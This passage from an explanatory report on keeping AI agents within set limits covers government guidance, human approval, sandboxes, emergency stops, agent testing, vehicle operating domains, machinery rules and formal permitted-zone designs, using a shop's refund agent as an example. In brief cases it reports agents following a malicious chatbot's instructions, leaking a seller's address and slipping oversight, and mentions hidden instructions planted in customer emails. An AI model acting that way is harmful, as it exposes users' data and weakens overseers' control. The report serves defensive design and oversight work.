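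IMDA sets no such limit. It allows riskier uses if the controls are strong enough, so its framework can present a payroll agent as a good example even though payroll would be hard to call a low-risk, non-sensitive task. The refund agent handles names, addresses and money, so a strict reading of the agencies' advice would restrict it to jobs such as finding the refund policy. Dayos followed the grading approach but ended up near the agencies' position for the riskiest tenth of its tickets, which its agent does not handle.

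The limit is less firm than it sounds because the agencies do not define "low-risk". They also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, including agreement among several agents followed by a person's approval, so they seem to expect some organisations to exceed the limit. They note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

Even specialists have trouble deciding which actions are low-risk. The NCSC has published a method for estimating the risk of automated actions in cyber defence, and the safest often consist of advising a person. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said more research was needed on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. One open question is whether AI can examine a system and show every network call the system could make.

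The agencies' ceiling is the better default for an organisation that cannot show that its limits work, which probably includes most small businesses. The organisation has to list the actions that count as "low-risk" so that somebody can check whether the condition is met. For example, the shop could let its agent look up orders and draft replies, and bar it from paying refunds, deleting records or changing permissions.

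### The agencies' prerequisites

An appendix to the six-agency guide lists what an organisation should do before it introduces agents. Ten items concern design:

- Require strong authentication, following established principles for building in security from the start.
- Make the system transparent enough to reveal signs of deception.
- Use recognised frameworks, such as zero trust (which treats no request as safe just because it comes from inside the network), the Application Security Verification Standard or OAuth2, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password.
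- Build the system in a secure sandbox, with encryption, limits on the rate of requests and cleaning of inputs.
- Give each role the minimum access it requires.
- Restrict permissions to the exact resources, operations and periods needed.
- Replace permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is done.
- Adjust permissions for each sub-task and withdraw any extra rights as soon as it ends.
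- Use secure protocols and safe default settings that comply with communication standards and security policies.
- Check that each message is intact and recent before using it.

Another eight concern development:

- Follow the US Department of War's principles for secure software development.
- Keep the application's scope small and watch its components for unusual behaviour.
- Include only components that the owner fully understands and whose risks the owner accepts, including any outside effects and processes they may trigger.
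- Consult frameworks such as NIST's Secure Software Development Framework or SLSA, which guards against tampering in the software supply chain.
- Manage the risks of components from other suppliers.
- Apply the organisation's existing governance and management policies.
- Model likely threats with catalogues such as the OWASP Top 10, MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE D3FEND, and choose protections accordingly.
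- Write incident response plans, and regularly test both the plans and the teams.

Most of this advice would be sensible for any important software. The agencies intend that, because they regard agents as IT systems that belong within an organisation's ordinary cyber security. Some items would work well as minimum conditions. For instance, an engineer can check whether the refund agent's payment credential expires, and a thief who stole a permanent one could make payments for months.

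Other items are too vague to bar a deployment. Taken literally, the requirement to understand every component fully would rule out every agent built on a language model, since the agencies describe agents' decision-making as opaque. The agencies presumably meant conventional software components.

The appendix also leaves out human approval and any means of stopping an agent in an emergency. The agencies discuss approval and interruption elsewhere in the guide, and in their conclusion they call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". An organisation that used only the appendix as its checklist would miss much of what they consider essential.

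### Several agents, and agents that move machines

Limits on a single agent may not be enough when several interact. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount to protect revenue. Agents at competing companies might also watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Researchers have studied this in conventional pricing software and are now studying it in agents built on language models.

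IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as separately. It prefers agents to exchange information in fixed formats, because free text makes it easier for unintended instructions to pass between them. It would also limit the memory they share. The six agencies would have different agents read material and act on it, and would bar agents from changing their own privileges. OpenAI's package store, where agents left one another notes and all shared the same credentials, had neither kind of separation.

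Both documents cover agents that control machines only briefly. IMDA's guide lists controlling devices among the things an agent's tools can do, but has no section on physical systems. The six agencies refer operators of industrial equipment to a separate CISA publication. An organisation that wants to connect an agent to a forklift would find useful advice on passwords and permissions, but no limits on speed or force and no explanation of how the machine should stop safely.

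### When a person has to approve

IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making a payment or sending a message. It also recommends that agents ask for approval when something looks unusual, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add system resets and outbound network connections to the actions that need approval, and recommend that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, since an agent could otherwise exempt itself.

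Approval protects the shop only if the agent can't act without it. IMDA wants the system to refuse an action by default when it can't reach the approver, or when nobody has set a rule for that type of action. For the refund agent, the payment company holds a large refund until a person confirms it through a channel the agent doesn't control.

The approver also has to pay attention. IMDA warns of alert fatigue, in which people stop reading requests carefully because there are too many, and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right. It reports no measurements of how often approvers miss a bad request. But the workload alone can make careful review unrealistic. An employee who reviews 300 refund requests a day needs five hours to spend one minute on each. Spending ten seconds on each takes only 50 minutes but leaves no time to read the customers' emails.

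Some organisations in the framework have tried to reduce the number of approval requests. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025, at first only for its own staff, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. In the second phase, it let users run the agents in sandboxes where some commands no longer need approval, to reduce the mental load on approvers. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs it to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, so CodeBuddy requires approval again if a later version of the command looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language.

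IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that the approver is accepting proposals without checking them, or that the agent's proposals are good. An organisation could find out which by occasionally inserting a request that ought to be refused and seeing whether anyone refuses it.

There is also evidence that human review helps. Britain's AI Security Institute found that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage in a case it reported on, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*. But this is one case, and investigating a strange event is a different task from approving 300 refunds. Investigation also doesn't always help. For example, OpenAI's staff investigated the 27 June alert and advised that the run did not need to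 stop.

Agents may also act faster than people can review their actions, as the NCSC warned in its summary of the six-agency guide (covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). Human approval therefore works best for a few serious actions that the approver can understand and has time to consider. For everything else, the shop would do better with a cap on payments or a smaller set of tools, since neither depends on a person's attention.

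### Sandboxes and immediate shutdown

The NCSC's interim advice is to run agents in a robust sandbox at all times, including in ordinary use. The sandbox should control what the agent can communicate with, on its own machine and over a network. For example, a shop's sandboxed refund agent could reach the shop's email, order records and payment company, but not the shop's payroll or an unknown website.

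*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains that the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose the controls. An agent might only make suggestions, act with a person's approval at each step, or act alone. The more freely it acts, the stronger the controls should be. Organisations should not rely on the model's built-in safety features, so a shop that buys its model from a large developer still has to set its own limits.

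The NCSC also says that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after the year's incidents that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough and that agents needed real-time oversight. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx said in Professional Security that somebody has to be able to stop the agent at two in the morning "without a meeting".

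For that to happen, a named person must be on call with the authority to act. The method must also work if the agent does not cooperate, which usually means cancelling its credentials and cutting its connections. The shop can test this before launch by cancelling the agent's payment credential halfway through a trial refund and checking that the payment company rejects the next request. If the agent can create other agents, the test must cover those agents too. OpenAI owned every part of its system and still overlooked one version of its research model for several days.

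Stopping an agent suddenly can leave work half done, such as a refund paid but not recorded, so the shop also needs a way to find and finish that work. Under IMDA's guidance, minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require the agent to pause until a person has assessed them.

An emergency stop is a strong candidate for a minimum condition because it either works or doesn't, and without one a small fault can continue until someone finds the right engineer. It cannot recover a payment that has already left the account, so the shop would also need the cap on refunds.

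### Testing whether the limits hold

On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, testers use it to examine whether an agent's result was right and how the agent reached it. They check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made, and what mistaken or unauthorised actions it could take. They also check whether the agent kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards work.

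A test that checks only results would miss some serious failures. The Straits Times describes a Meta agent that shared a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to turn up without the seller's knowledge. A tester who checked only whether the agent had arranged a buyer's visit might have passed it.

IMDA's framework includes an example of how to test a boundary. City Developments Limited, a property company in Singapore, wanted to know whether an internal agent that answered employees' questions would reveal information to people who had no right to see it. The testing company Knovel used seven accounts with different permissions. From restricted accounts, its testers asked indirect questions about other parts of the business, such as a hotel's last-quarter revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly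 correct versions of its own confidential instructions to see whether it would correct them.

Tests of this kind have found problems. When Google and the Singapore government tested computer-using agents, one that filled in social assistance applications often included unnecessary personal details. In another trial, an agent sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses after a malicious chatbot told it to.

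Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, advised on the new kit. It extends IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers applications such as chatbots and listed agents as future work. The earlier kit advises organisations on how to decide what score is good enough, but leaves the decision to them. The Straits Times describes the new kit as a starting point and mentions no score that would bar an agent from use. On the same day, IMDA announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others, including Knovel.

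### Voluntary advice

No organisation has to follow any of these documents. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes Singapore's framework as guidance and the earlier testing kit as voluntary. The six agencies make recommendations and disclaim liability for losses from relying on them. The NCSC expects formal guidance to replace its August advice. A company that ignores the guides may still face legal consequences if its agent causes harm.

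The case studies in IMDA's framework show that some companies have put parts of the advice into practice. Those companies volunteered, described their own work and had an incentive to choose successes, so the case studies reveal little about other companies. Others may also be cautious. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world* summarises an event where a speaker from IBM said that most of the company's clients in the region were keen on agents that carry out several steps but were limiting the agents' autonomy for now. He did not say whether any government guide had influenced these clients.

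Black Duck, a software security company, found that 84 per cent of teams wanted a person to check an agent's output before it reached a live system, but only 30 per cent had a formally governed process for AI coding tools, according to Professional Security. This suggests that many organisations have not yet acted on their own intentions, although Black Duck benefits from worries about security and the two figures measure slightly different things. A team may review every change carefully without a formal process, but it would have trouble proving this to a customer if an agent deleted the customer's data.

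## Automated vehicles and machines with a defined operating zone

Government advice on AI agents does not define "low-risk" and barely covers machines that move. Makers of driverless cars and industrial machines have had to deal with both problems. They tend to start by writing down the conditions in which the machine can work safely and building it to stop when those conditions are no longer met.

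### What the operational design domain specifies

Standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, defines an automated driving system's operational design domain as the conditions the system was built to handle. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition, which covers weather, place, time of day, and any types of traffic or road that must be present or absent. J3016 also grades automation. At level 3 the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over, and at level 4 it needs no one to take over as long as it stays inside its domain. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its domain would have no limits.

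ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard numbered ISO 34503, explains how to write a domain down. It sorts the conditions into three groups:

- Scenery covers whatever stays in one place: types of road, lanes, slopes, signs, surfaces and junctions. It also includes special zones, such as school streets, ports, and streets where tall buildings interfere with signals.
- Environmental conditions cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and connectivity. A weak data connection therefore counts as a condition in the same way as a snowstorm.
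- Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself.

ISO wants measurable limits. If a car can handle only light rain, its maker should give a figure, such as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Limits can also depend on one another. For example, a car may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

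If a maker names a broad category, ISO treats everything under it as included. A maker that lists rainfall without specifying an amount is claiming that the car can drive in very heavy rain. Likewise, a zone includes every street inside it unless the maker excludes one. This discourages vague domains, because they commit the maker to handling more situations.

The domain describes the conditions the car is designed to handle, and ISO uses a separate term for the conditions where it will actually operate. The two may differ. For example, a city may get snow twice a winter even though its driverless taxis can't drive in snow. ISO accepts this mismatch if the taxis have a safe way to deal with it. It also acknowledges that, in practice, no written domain will cover everything that can happen on a street. The manufacturer sets the domain's boundaries, but ISO says the developer should compare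 the domain with the needs of regulators, users and local authorities before deployment. A city council can also specify its own domain in a contract for a taxi service.

The links between conditions are the hardest part to write. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that a range for one quantity can be obvious while its dependence on the others is almost impossible to settle in advance, especially where weather is involved. They work at the German Aerospace Center and propose to derive the domain from recorded data. Engineers gather records of conditions that they accept as inside the domain. Each record gives any new set of conditions a score, α, between 0 and 1, which falls as the two become less alike. The method combines the scores as

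1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…

and treats the new conditions as inside the domain if the result reaches a threshold. Two records that score 0.5 and 0.4, for example, combine to 0.7. Engineers can also supply records of conditions that lie outside, and the method shrinks the reach of nearby records until every one of these falls below the threshold.

The method gives conditions unlike any on record a score close to zero and excludes them, which is the cautious choice. Christensen and colleagues tested it on artificial data and one case from aviation. The method depends on the records being sorted correctly and on a sensible measure of how similar two situations are.

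### How a vehicle leaves its domain safely

Defining a vehicle's operating conditions protects people only if the vehicle can detect when it is leaving them. Guidance from the University of York calls for evidence that the vehicle drives safely within its conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It can hand control back to a driver or reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as standing still at the roadside. "Fallback state" is the general term for the safe condition a system must reach when it fails or leaves its permitted conditions. A manufacturer that can't show that its vehicle is safe enough within the conditions it first chose may have to narrow them.

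Under ISO 34503, the car compares its sensor data with its written operating domain in close to real time. It also has to predict when it will reach the domain's boundary, early enough to act. If it is about to leave the domain, the car can move to its fallback state, alert a waiting person to take over, or continue in a weaker mode, for example at a lower speed. The standard does not specify how the monitoring should work, so the maker has to design it and show that it is good enough.

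Consider a driverless taxi that serves the mapped streets of a city by a river. Its domain allows 60 km/h when its sensors can see at least 100 metres, and 40 km/h when they can see between 30 and 100. Below 30 metres it may not drive. (The figures are invented, but a taxi that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 18 from 40.) One evening, heavy fog arrives:

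1. The cameras lose contrast and the laser sensors pick up echoes from the droplets. The taxi estimates that it can see 80 metres and slows to 40 km/h.
2. Weather reports and readings from other taxis suggest that visibility near the river will soon fall below 30 metres. The operator stops taking bookings there.
3. The taxi has a passenger but no driver to take over. While it can still see well enough, it picks a legal stopping place from its map, pulls in, switches on its hazard lights, and alerts the passenger and the operator.
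4. If the fog thickens faster than forecast, the taxi brakes and stops in its lane. A car behind might hit it, but that is better than driving on without being able to see.
5. The taxi refuses to set off again until visibility is back within its limits, or until the operator sends somebody to collect it.

A limit on location alone would not have stopped the taxi, because it never left its mapped streets. ISO calls for manufacturers to test the car inside its operating domain, across the boundary and outside it, including whether the car starts when it shouldn't.

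### How Cruise lost its permits

A fallback can cause harm too. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull out of traffic, a fallback meant to make that situation safer. It dragged the woman about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

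The taxi was operating where and when it had permission to. After the crash, staying still would have been safer than pulling over. Pulling over is a good response to most crashes, but it requires the car to detect correctly what is around and beneath it, and a car that has just crashed may fail to do so. A fallback that requires further movement therefore needs its own checks.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, mainly because it found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said the video Cruise first showed its officials ended before the taxi started moving again. Cruise disputed this, but in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and it agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors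 stopped funding the taxi business the following month.

The department could suspend Cruise quickly because the company needed a permit to operate. The software agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 had no permit that anyone could suspend.

### The rules for automated vehicles in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to the rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A parallel global technical regulation contains similar requirements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the new rules were expected to enter into force about a month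 after adoption.

Under these rules, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life. The manufacturer must also show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. The car must record safety data, and the manufacturer must monitor and report how its cars perform after they go on sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel regulation also requires a documented safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

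The working group behind the rules has deferred work on a common way to describe operational design domains, connectivity, and remote assistance, in which office staff help a car that is stuck, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Two manufacturers could therefore describe the same limits in ways that are hard to compare. In a May 2026 draft, the drafters proposed changing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table to a fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The newer wording suits the taxi that stops in its lane in fog, because stopping reduces the risk but does not make it minimal. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and cautioned against treating them as definitive proof that the technology works.

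The United States supported the rules but does not use the UN system of vehicle approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the US federal road safety agency announced in July 2026 that it was updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The states largely decide whether companies may carry passengers without a driver, as in Cruise's case in California.

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act's test is whether a car can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances its maker intends. The government must write a statement of safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. The Act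 also makes it an offence for that company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, which is roughly what California accused Cruise of doing. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

A principle as broad as "careful and competent" has to be turned into something an assessor can check. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, does this with a safety case, in which the maker states its claims about the car, argues for each one and supplies evidence. An independent assessor then looks for gaps. The standard sets no pass mark for miles driven or crashes avoided. For the taxi in the fog, one claim might be that it always stops before visibility falls below 30 metres. Sensor trials in fog could support the claim, and the operator would then count how often a taxi on the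 road was in visibility below the limit without detecting it. Even a few such cases would show that the argument was flawed, possibly before anyone was hurt.

### Crash records of driverless fleets

The best-known safety figures come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Its researchers published a paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 comparing the crash record of its cars over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

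Waymo has to report even very minor crashes, while human drivers often don't report theirs, so the researchers concentrated on more serious outcomes and adjusted some of the human figures for missing reports. They also matched the human figures to the kinds of road and the parts of each city where the taxis drove, because a taxi that avoids dangerous roads would otherwise look safer than it is.

The results are good evidence that the taxis crash less often than people do in the same places. But Waymo's own staff did the work, and serious crashes were so few that the size of the reduction is uncertain. Most of the miles were driven in cities with mild winters, so they provide little evidence about safety in snow. The study compared the taxis with ordinary drivers, so it doesn't show whether the taxis would meet the British standard. The figures also apply only to Waymo's cars within Waymo's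 domain, and could not have been used to infer the safety of Cruise's cars, even though Cruise also drove in San Francisco.

### Machines that must keep to a task and a space

From January 2027, makers of most machines sold in the European Union must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It covers warehouse forklifts but excludes cars, aircraft, weapons and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

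One of its requirements is that control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy must not cause a machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". For the forklift, the task might be to carry pallets of kettles from the loading bay to the shelves, and the movement space might be three marked aisles. Moving a pallet into the staff canteen or lifting a load above the permitted height would break the limit on space. Pushing a broken-down van out of the loading bay would break the limit on the task, even if the forklift stayed inside the aisles.

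The limit on space is much easier to enforce than the limit on the job. The maker can fit a separate controller that cuts the power when the forklift crosses a line, regardless of why. No sensor detects that a machine has begun a different job, so the maker has to define the job by things sensors can detect, such as weight, height, speed and the label on a pallet.

The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving behaviour". A forklift that keeps learning from its own journeys presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether the rule covers a forklift directed by a language model that stays the same after sale but whose behaviour can change with every instruction or document it reads. A cautious manufacturer would assume the rule applies.

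The same part of the regulation contains duties on records and correction:

- The maker must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and to keep that data for one year.
- A log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must cover the five years after each upload.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
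- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

The records exist only to show authorities who make a reasoned request that the machine complies, so this rule does not entitle an injured worker to see them.

The regulation's requirements for stopping apply to machines in general. The stop control must override the start controls, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works at all times and in every mode. Releasing it must not restart the machine, and it may back up other protective measures but not replace them. Where several machines work together, the stop controls must be able to halt all connected equipment whose continued movement could be dangerous. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard, so a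 forklift that receives commands from a remote model must be able to stop safely on its own.

Before a machine goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. Manufacturers can do this themselves for many machines, but an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, according to a European Parliament summary. A learning system that controls when a forklift brakes for a person would therefore need an outside assessment.

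In July 2026 the European Union passed a package of amendments, known as the omnibus, that removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The omnibus did not change the regulation's wording on task and movement space. Until the Commission's additions take effect, that wording will be among the main European safety requirements specific to machines of this kind.

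### Safeguards around industrial robots

Factories have had to confine robots to a defined space for decades, and ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, sets out how. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the finished installation, because an arm that is harmless when packing biscuits can be deadly when it holds a cutting tool.

The standard starts with all the space that the robot and anything it is holding could reach. The installer then fits limits, such as mechanical stops or safety-rated software, that confine the robot to a smaller restricted space. The two spaces closely resemble an agent's action space and its permitted-action zone, except that the hardware enforces the smaller one. Fences, light beams or scanners protect the safeguarded space around the restricted space. If a person opens the gate or breaks a beam, the robot makes a protective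 stop.

Unlike an emergency stop, a protective stop is triggered automatically by a safeguard and lets the robot keep its place in its program. Work can resume soon after the person has left and somebody has deliberately reset the system. The short interruption matters for safety because workers are tempted to disable a safeguard that halts production for an hour every time it operates. Where people and robots have to share a space, the installer can make the robot slow down as a person approaches, or limit its force so that contact does not injure anyone.

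These safeguards do not depend on the robot judging a situation well. The fence works whether the robot is following its program, malfunctioning or obeying an intruder, as long as the intruder cannot also change the safety controls.

### What carries over to software agents

A shop that deploys a refund agent can borrow much from these rules. When it defines the agent's permitted-action zone, it can follow ISO and treat a broad category as including everything under it. Permitting "customer emails" would then authorise replies to legal threats and reports of house fires, so the shop would probably choose something narrower. It can also test the agent at the edges of its domain and check that the agent refuses to start work outside it. Researchers have begun to adapt the operational design domain to agents built on language models.

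An AI agent also needs a fallback state. If it finds that an order doesn't match the payment record, its safest fallback is usually to leave everything as it is, hold the refund and pass the case to a person. An agent that first tries to fix the problem, by reversing a payment or deleting a duplicate record, may be acting on a mistaken view of the situation, as the Cruise vehicle did. The shop should also make the stop as easy to recover from as a protective stop, by saving the agent's place so that staff can resume the case in a minute. Otherwise staff will learn to raise the limits until the agent no longer interrupts them.

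But stopping reduces risk less for a software agent than for a car. Most of the danger from a taxi comes from its speed and ends when it stops, whereas the emails and payments an agent has already sent continue to have effects.

It is also harder to tell when an AI agent has left its domain than when a vehicle has. A vehicle's sensors can detect fog, and a road with 40 metres of visibility is much like one with 45. But two emails that differ by a single word can call for opposite responses. A method like that of Christensen and colleagues, which judges new conditions by their similarity to old ones, would have trouble with a complaint that an attacker has deliberately made to look like genuine ones, apart from a hidden instruction.

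*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, a GPT-4-era essay by a member of a European working group on AI standards, expressed doubt that the car industry's methods could work for language models. Carmakers rate the failure of a part by how bad an accident could be, how likely the failure is to cause one, and how easily the driver could avoid it. The essay argued that nobody knew enough about what the models could do to estimate the worst case, and that the models did not divide into parts that engineers could assess separately. It called for systems whose failures stay within predictable, even if wide, bounds, much as air traffic rules keep aircraft a set distance apart.

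This objection is stronger for a model in general than for an agent with a few tools. A cap on each refund and on the daily total works like a robot's fence. It limits what the shop can lose in payments, even if no one understands how the model failed.

The effects of a message have no such bound. A surveyor can map a street, and most of the map will still be right next month, but nobody can predict everything an email might lead to. The refund agent might write to a permitted address, at a permitted hour, about a genuine order, and tell the customer that a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use until the replacement arrives. The message would meet every limit in the agent's operating domain, and no sensor would show what the customer did next. The shop can reduce the danger by restricting the agent to approved wording about safety, or by having a person read those replies before they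 go out.

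## Formal definitions of an agent's permitted zone

A shop can describe its refund agent's permitted zone in plain English, but a payment system can't enforce that description. Since 2025, several researchers have proposed ways to define the zone precisely enough for a program to check each action against it. Some would limit the actions themselves, while others would limit the number of actions in a row, how strongly an agent pursues its goals, or its freedom from human supervision. Most of these proposals have not been implemented.

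### Three layers of checks

The most detailed proposal is a system with three layers. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single filter can keep an agent safe, because the facts it would need become available at different times. A program can compare a plan with the user's request before the agent acts, but it can judge the surroundings only once it has sensor data, and a movement only while it is happening.

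Their example is a service robot that looks in on residents. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check how the residents are, bring water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which then goes through the three layers:

1. The user layer checks that the caregiver has the authority to give the instruction. It also checks that the plan does what she asked and no more, and that it follows the rules and certain ethical limits. It would reject a plan that left out the water, entered a room during rest hours without permission, or took the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. It can approve a plan, ask for clarification or refuse.
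2. The operational layer estimates the state of the surroundings and checks whether they fall within the robot's operational design domain, which here includes privacy and access rules as well as physical conditions. If they do, the plan passes whole. Otherwise the layer cuts the plan down to its valid part. If a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, it removes that visit, notifies the caregiver and lets the other two go ahead. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so it also sets a maximum speed.
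3. The functional layer supervises the robot's movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm as it hands over the water. If somebody has rearranged the furniture in Room 18, it reports the obstacle to the layers above so that the system can make a new plan.

Each layer can set caps and zones. A cap is a maximum for a quantity such as speed or force. A zone, as Bensalem and colleagues use the word, is a place, time or type of task that is off limits, so it is the opposite of a permitted-action zone. Where the layers differ, the strictest limit wins:

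final cap = min(cap₁, cap₂, cap₃)

final forbidden zone = zone₁ ∪ zone₂ ∪ zone₃

A list of forbidden areas allows anything that nobody thought to forbid. The operational layer therefore also sets what Bensalem and colleagues call an autonomy envelope, written (L, Π, H). L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of actions and tools the agent may use, and H is how long it may run before a checkpoint. The envelope shrinks when conditions get worse. It is the part of the proposal closest to a permitted-action zone because it states what the agent may do.

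Bensalem and colleagues claim to prove that three layers are the minimum. According to the proof, any design with fewer stages either misses one of the checks or carries out all three in sequence inside a single component. The claim is hard to refute because any two-stage design that worked would count as having three layers. Separating the layers is still good practical advice, because an auditor can test three separate checks more easily than one component that mixes them.

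The scheme suits a robot better than a software agent. A software agent that issues refunds, for example, has no speed or force to limit, and it can't plan until it has read the customer's email, which is part of its surroundings. A shop would have to repeat the checks before every payment.

### What the guarantee assumes

Each layer comes with a conditional promise: if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a certain probability. The user layer assumes that an authorised person made the request. Its guarantee then serves as the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee serves as the functional layer's. The probability that all three guarantees hold is

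P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. At that rate, something would go wrong in about one run in seven. If an inspector knows only each layer's own success rate, say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the guaranteed minimum for the overall rate is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2, or 0.77. If failing sensors reduce the operational layer's rate from 0.90 to 0.75, the minimum falls to 0.62, and improving both other layers to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73. A developer therefore can't make up for a weak layer by perfecting the strong ones.

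Bensalem and colleagues mistakenly present one of the other formulas as a tighter minimum that accounts for how often two layers fail together. The formula gives 0.830, but their exact calculation from the same figures gives 0.826, and a minimum can't exceed the true value. The formula counts as safe the runs in which all three layers fail, which are 0.4 per cent of the total in this example. It is therefore a maximum, and an inspector who relied on it as a minimum would overrate the system. The error would be largest when all the layers use the same language model and one fault disables them together.

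The paper contains no experiments. Its probabilities are estimates based on other researchers' tests of similar components. Bensalem and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent for safety, but they accept that this result is consistent with their argument and does not prove it.

Nobody yet knows how to measure the real probabilities. Standard statistical guarantees assume independent samples, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. The shop would also have to repeat every measurement whenever the developer updated the model. Bensalem and colleagues describe their formulas as a target for certification "rather than deployable certificates". Their work supports separating the checks, but it doesn't give a shop or a regulator a pass mark.

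### A zone for the refund agent

Suppose the kitchen shop starts selling in euros and sets a limit of 200 euros for a single refund. It could define its agent's zone as follows:

- **Tools:** the agent may read the refund inbox, look up orders, request a refund, send a reply based on a template and pass a case to a member of staff. It has no other tools.
- **Purpose:** the order is less than 30 days old and the customer reports a fault or a missing parcel.
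- **Amount:** each refund is at most 200 euros and no more than the customer paid for the item.
- **Recipient:** the money goes to the card used for the order.
- **Daily total:** all refunds in a day add up to at most 2,000 euros.

The shop also needs a program that applies these rules. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* outlines one. A responsible person writes a mandate that contains the rules, an expiry date and the name of someone who takes over cases outside it. The agent can propose actions but can't change the mandate. A separate program compares each proposal with the fixed rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to the named person. A second language model then examines the proposals that passed, in case one follows the rules but would still do harm. This model can block or refer a proposal that the rules allow, but it can't approve one that they don't.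 Haryanto leaves building and testing the design to future work.

On a Tuesday afternoon, the agent has already refunded 1,500 euros when three emails arrive:

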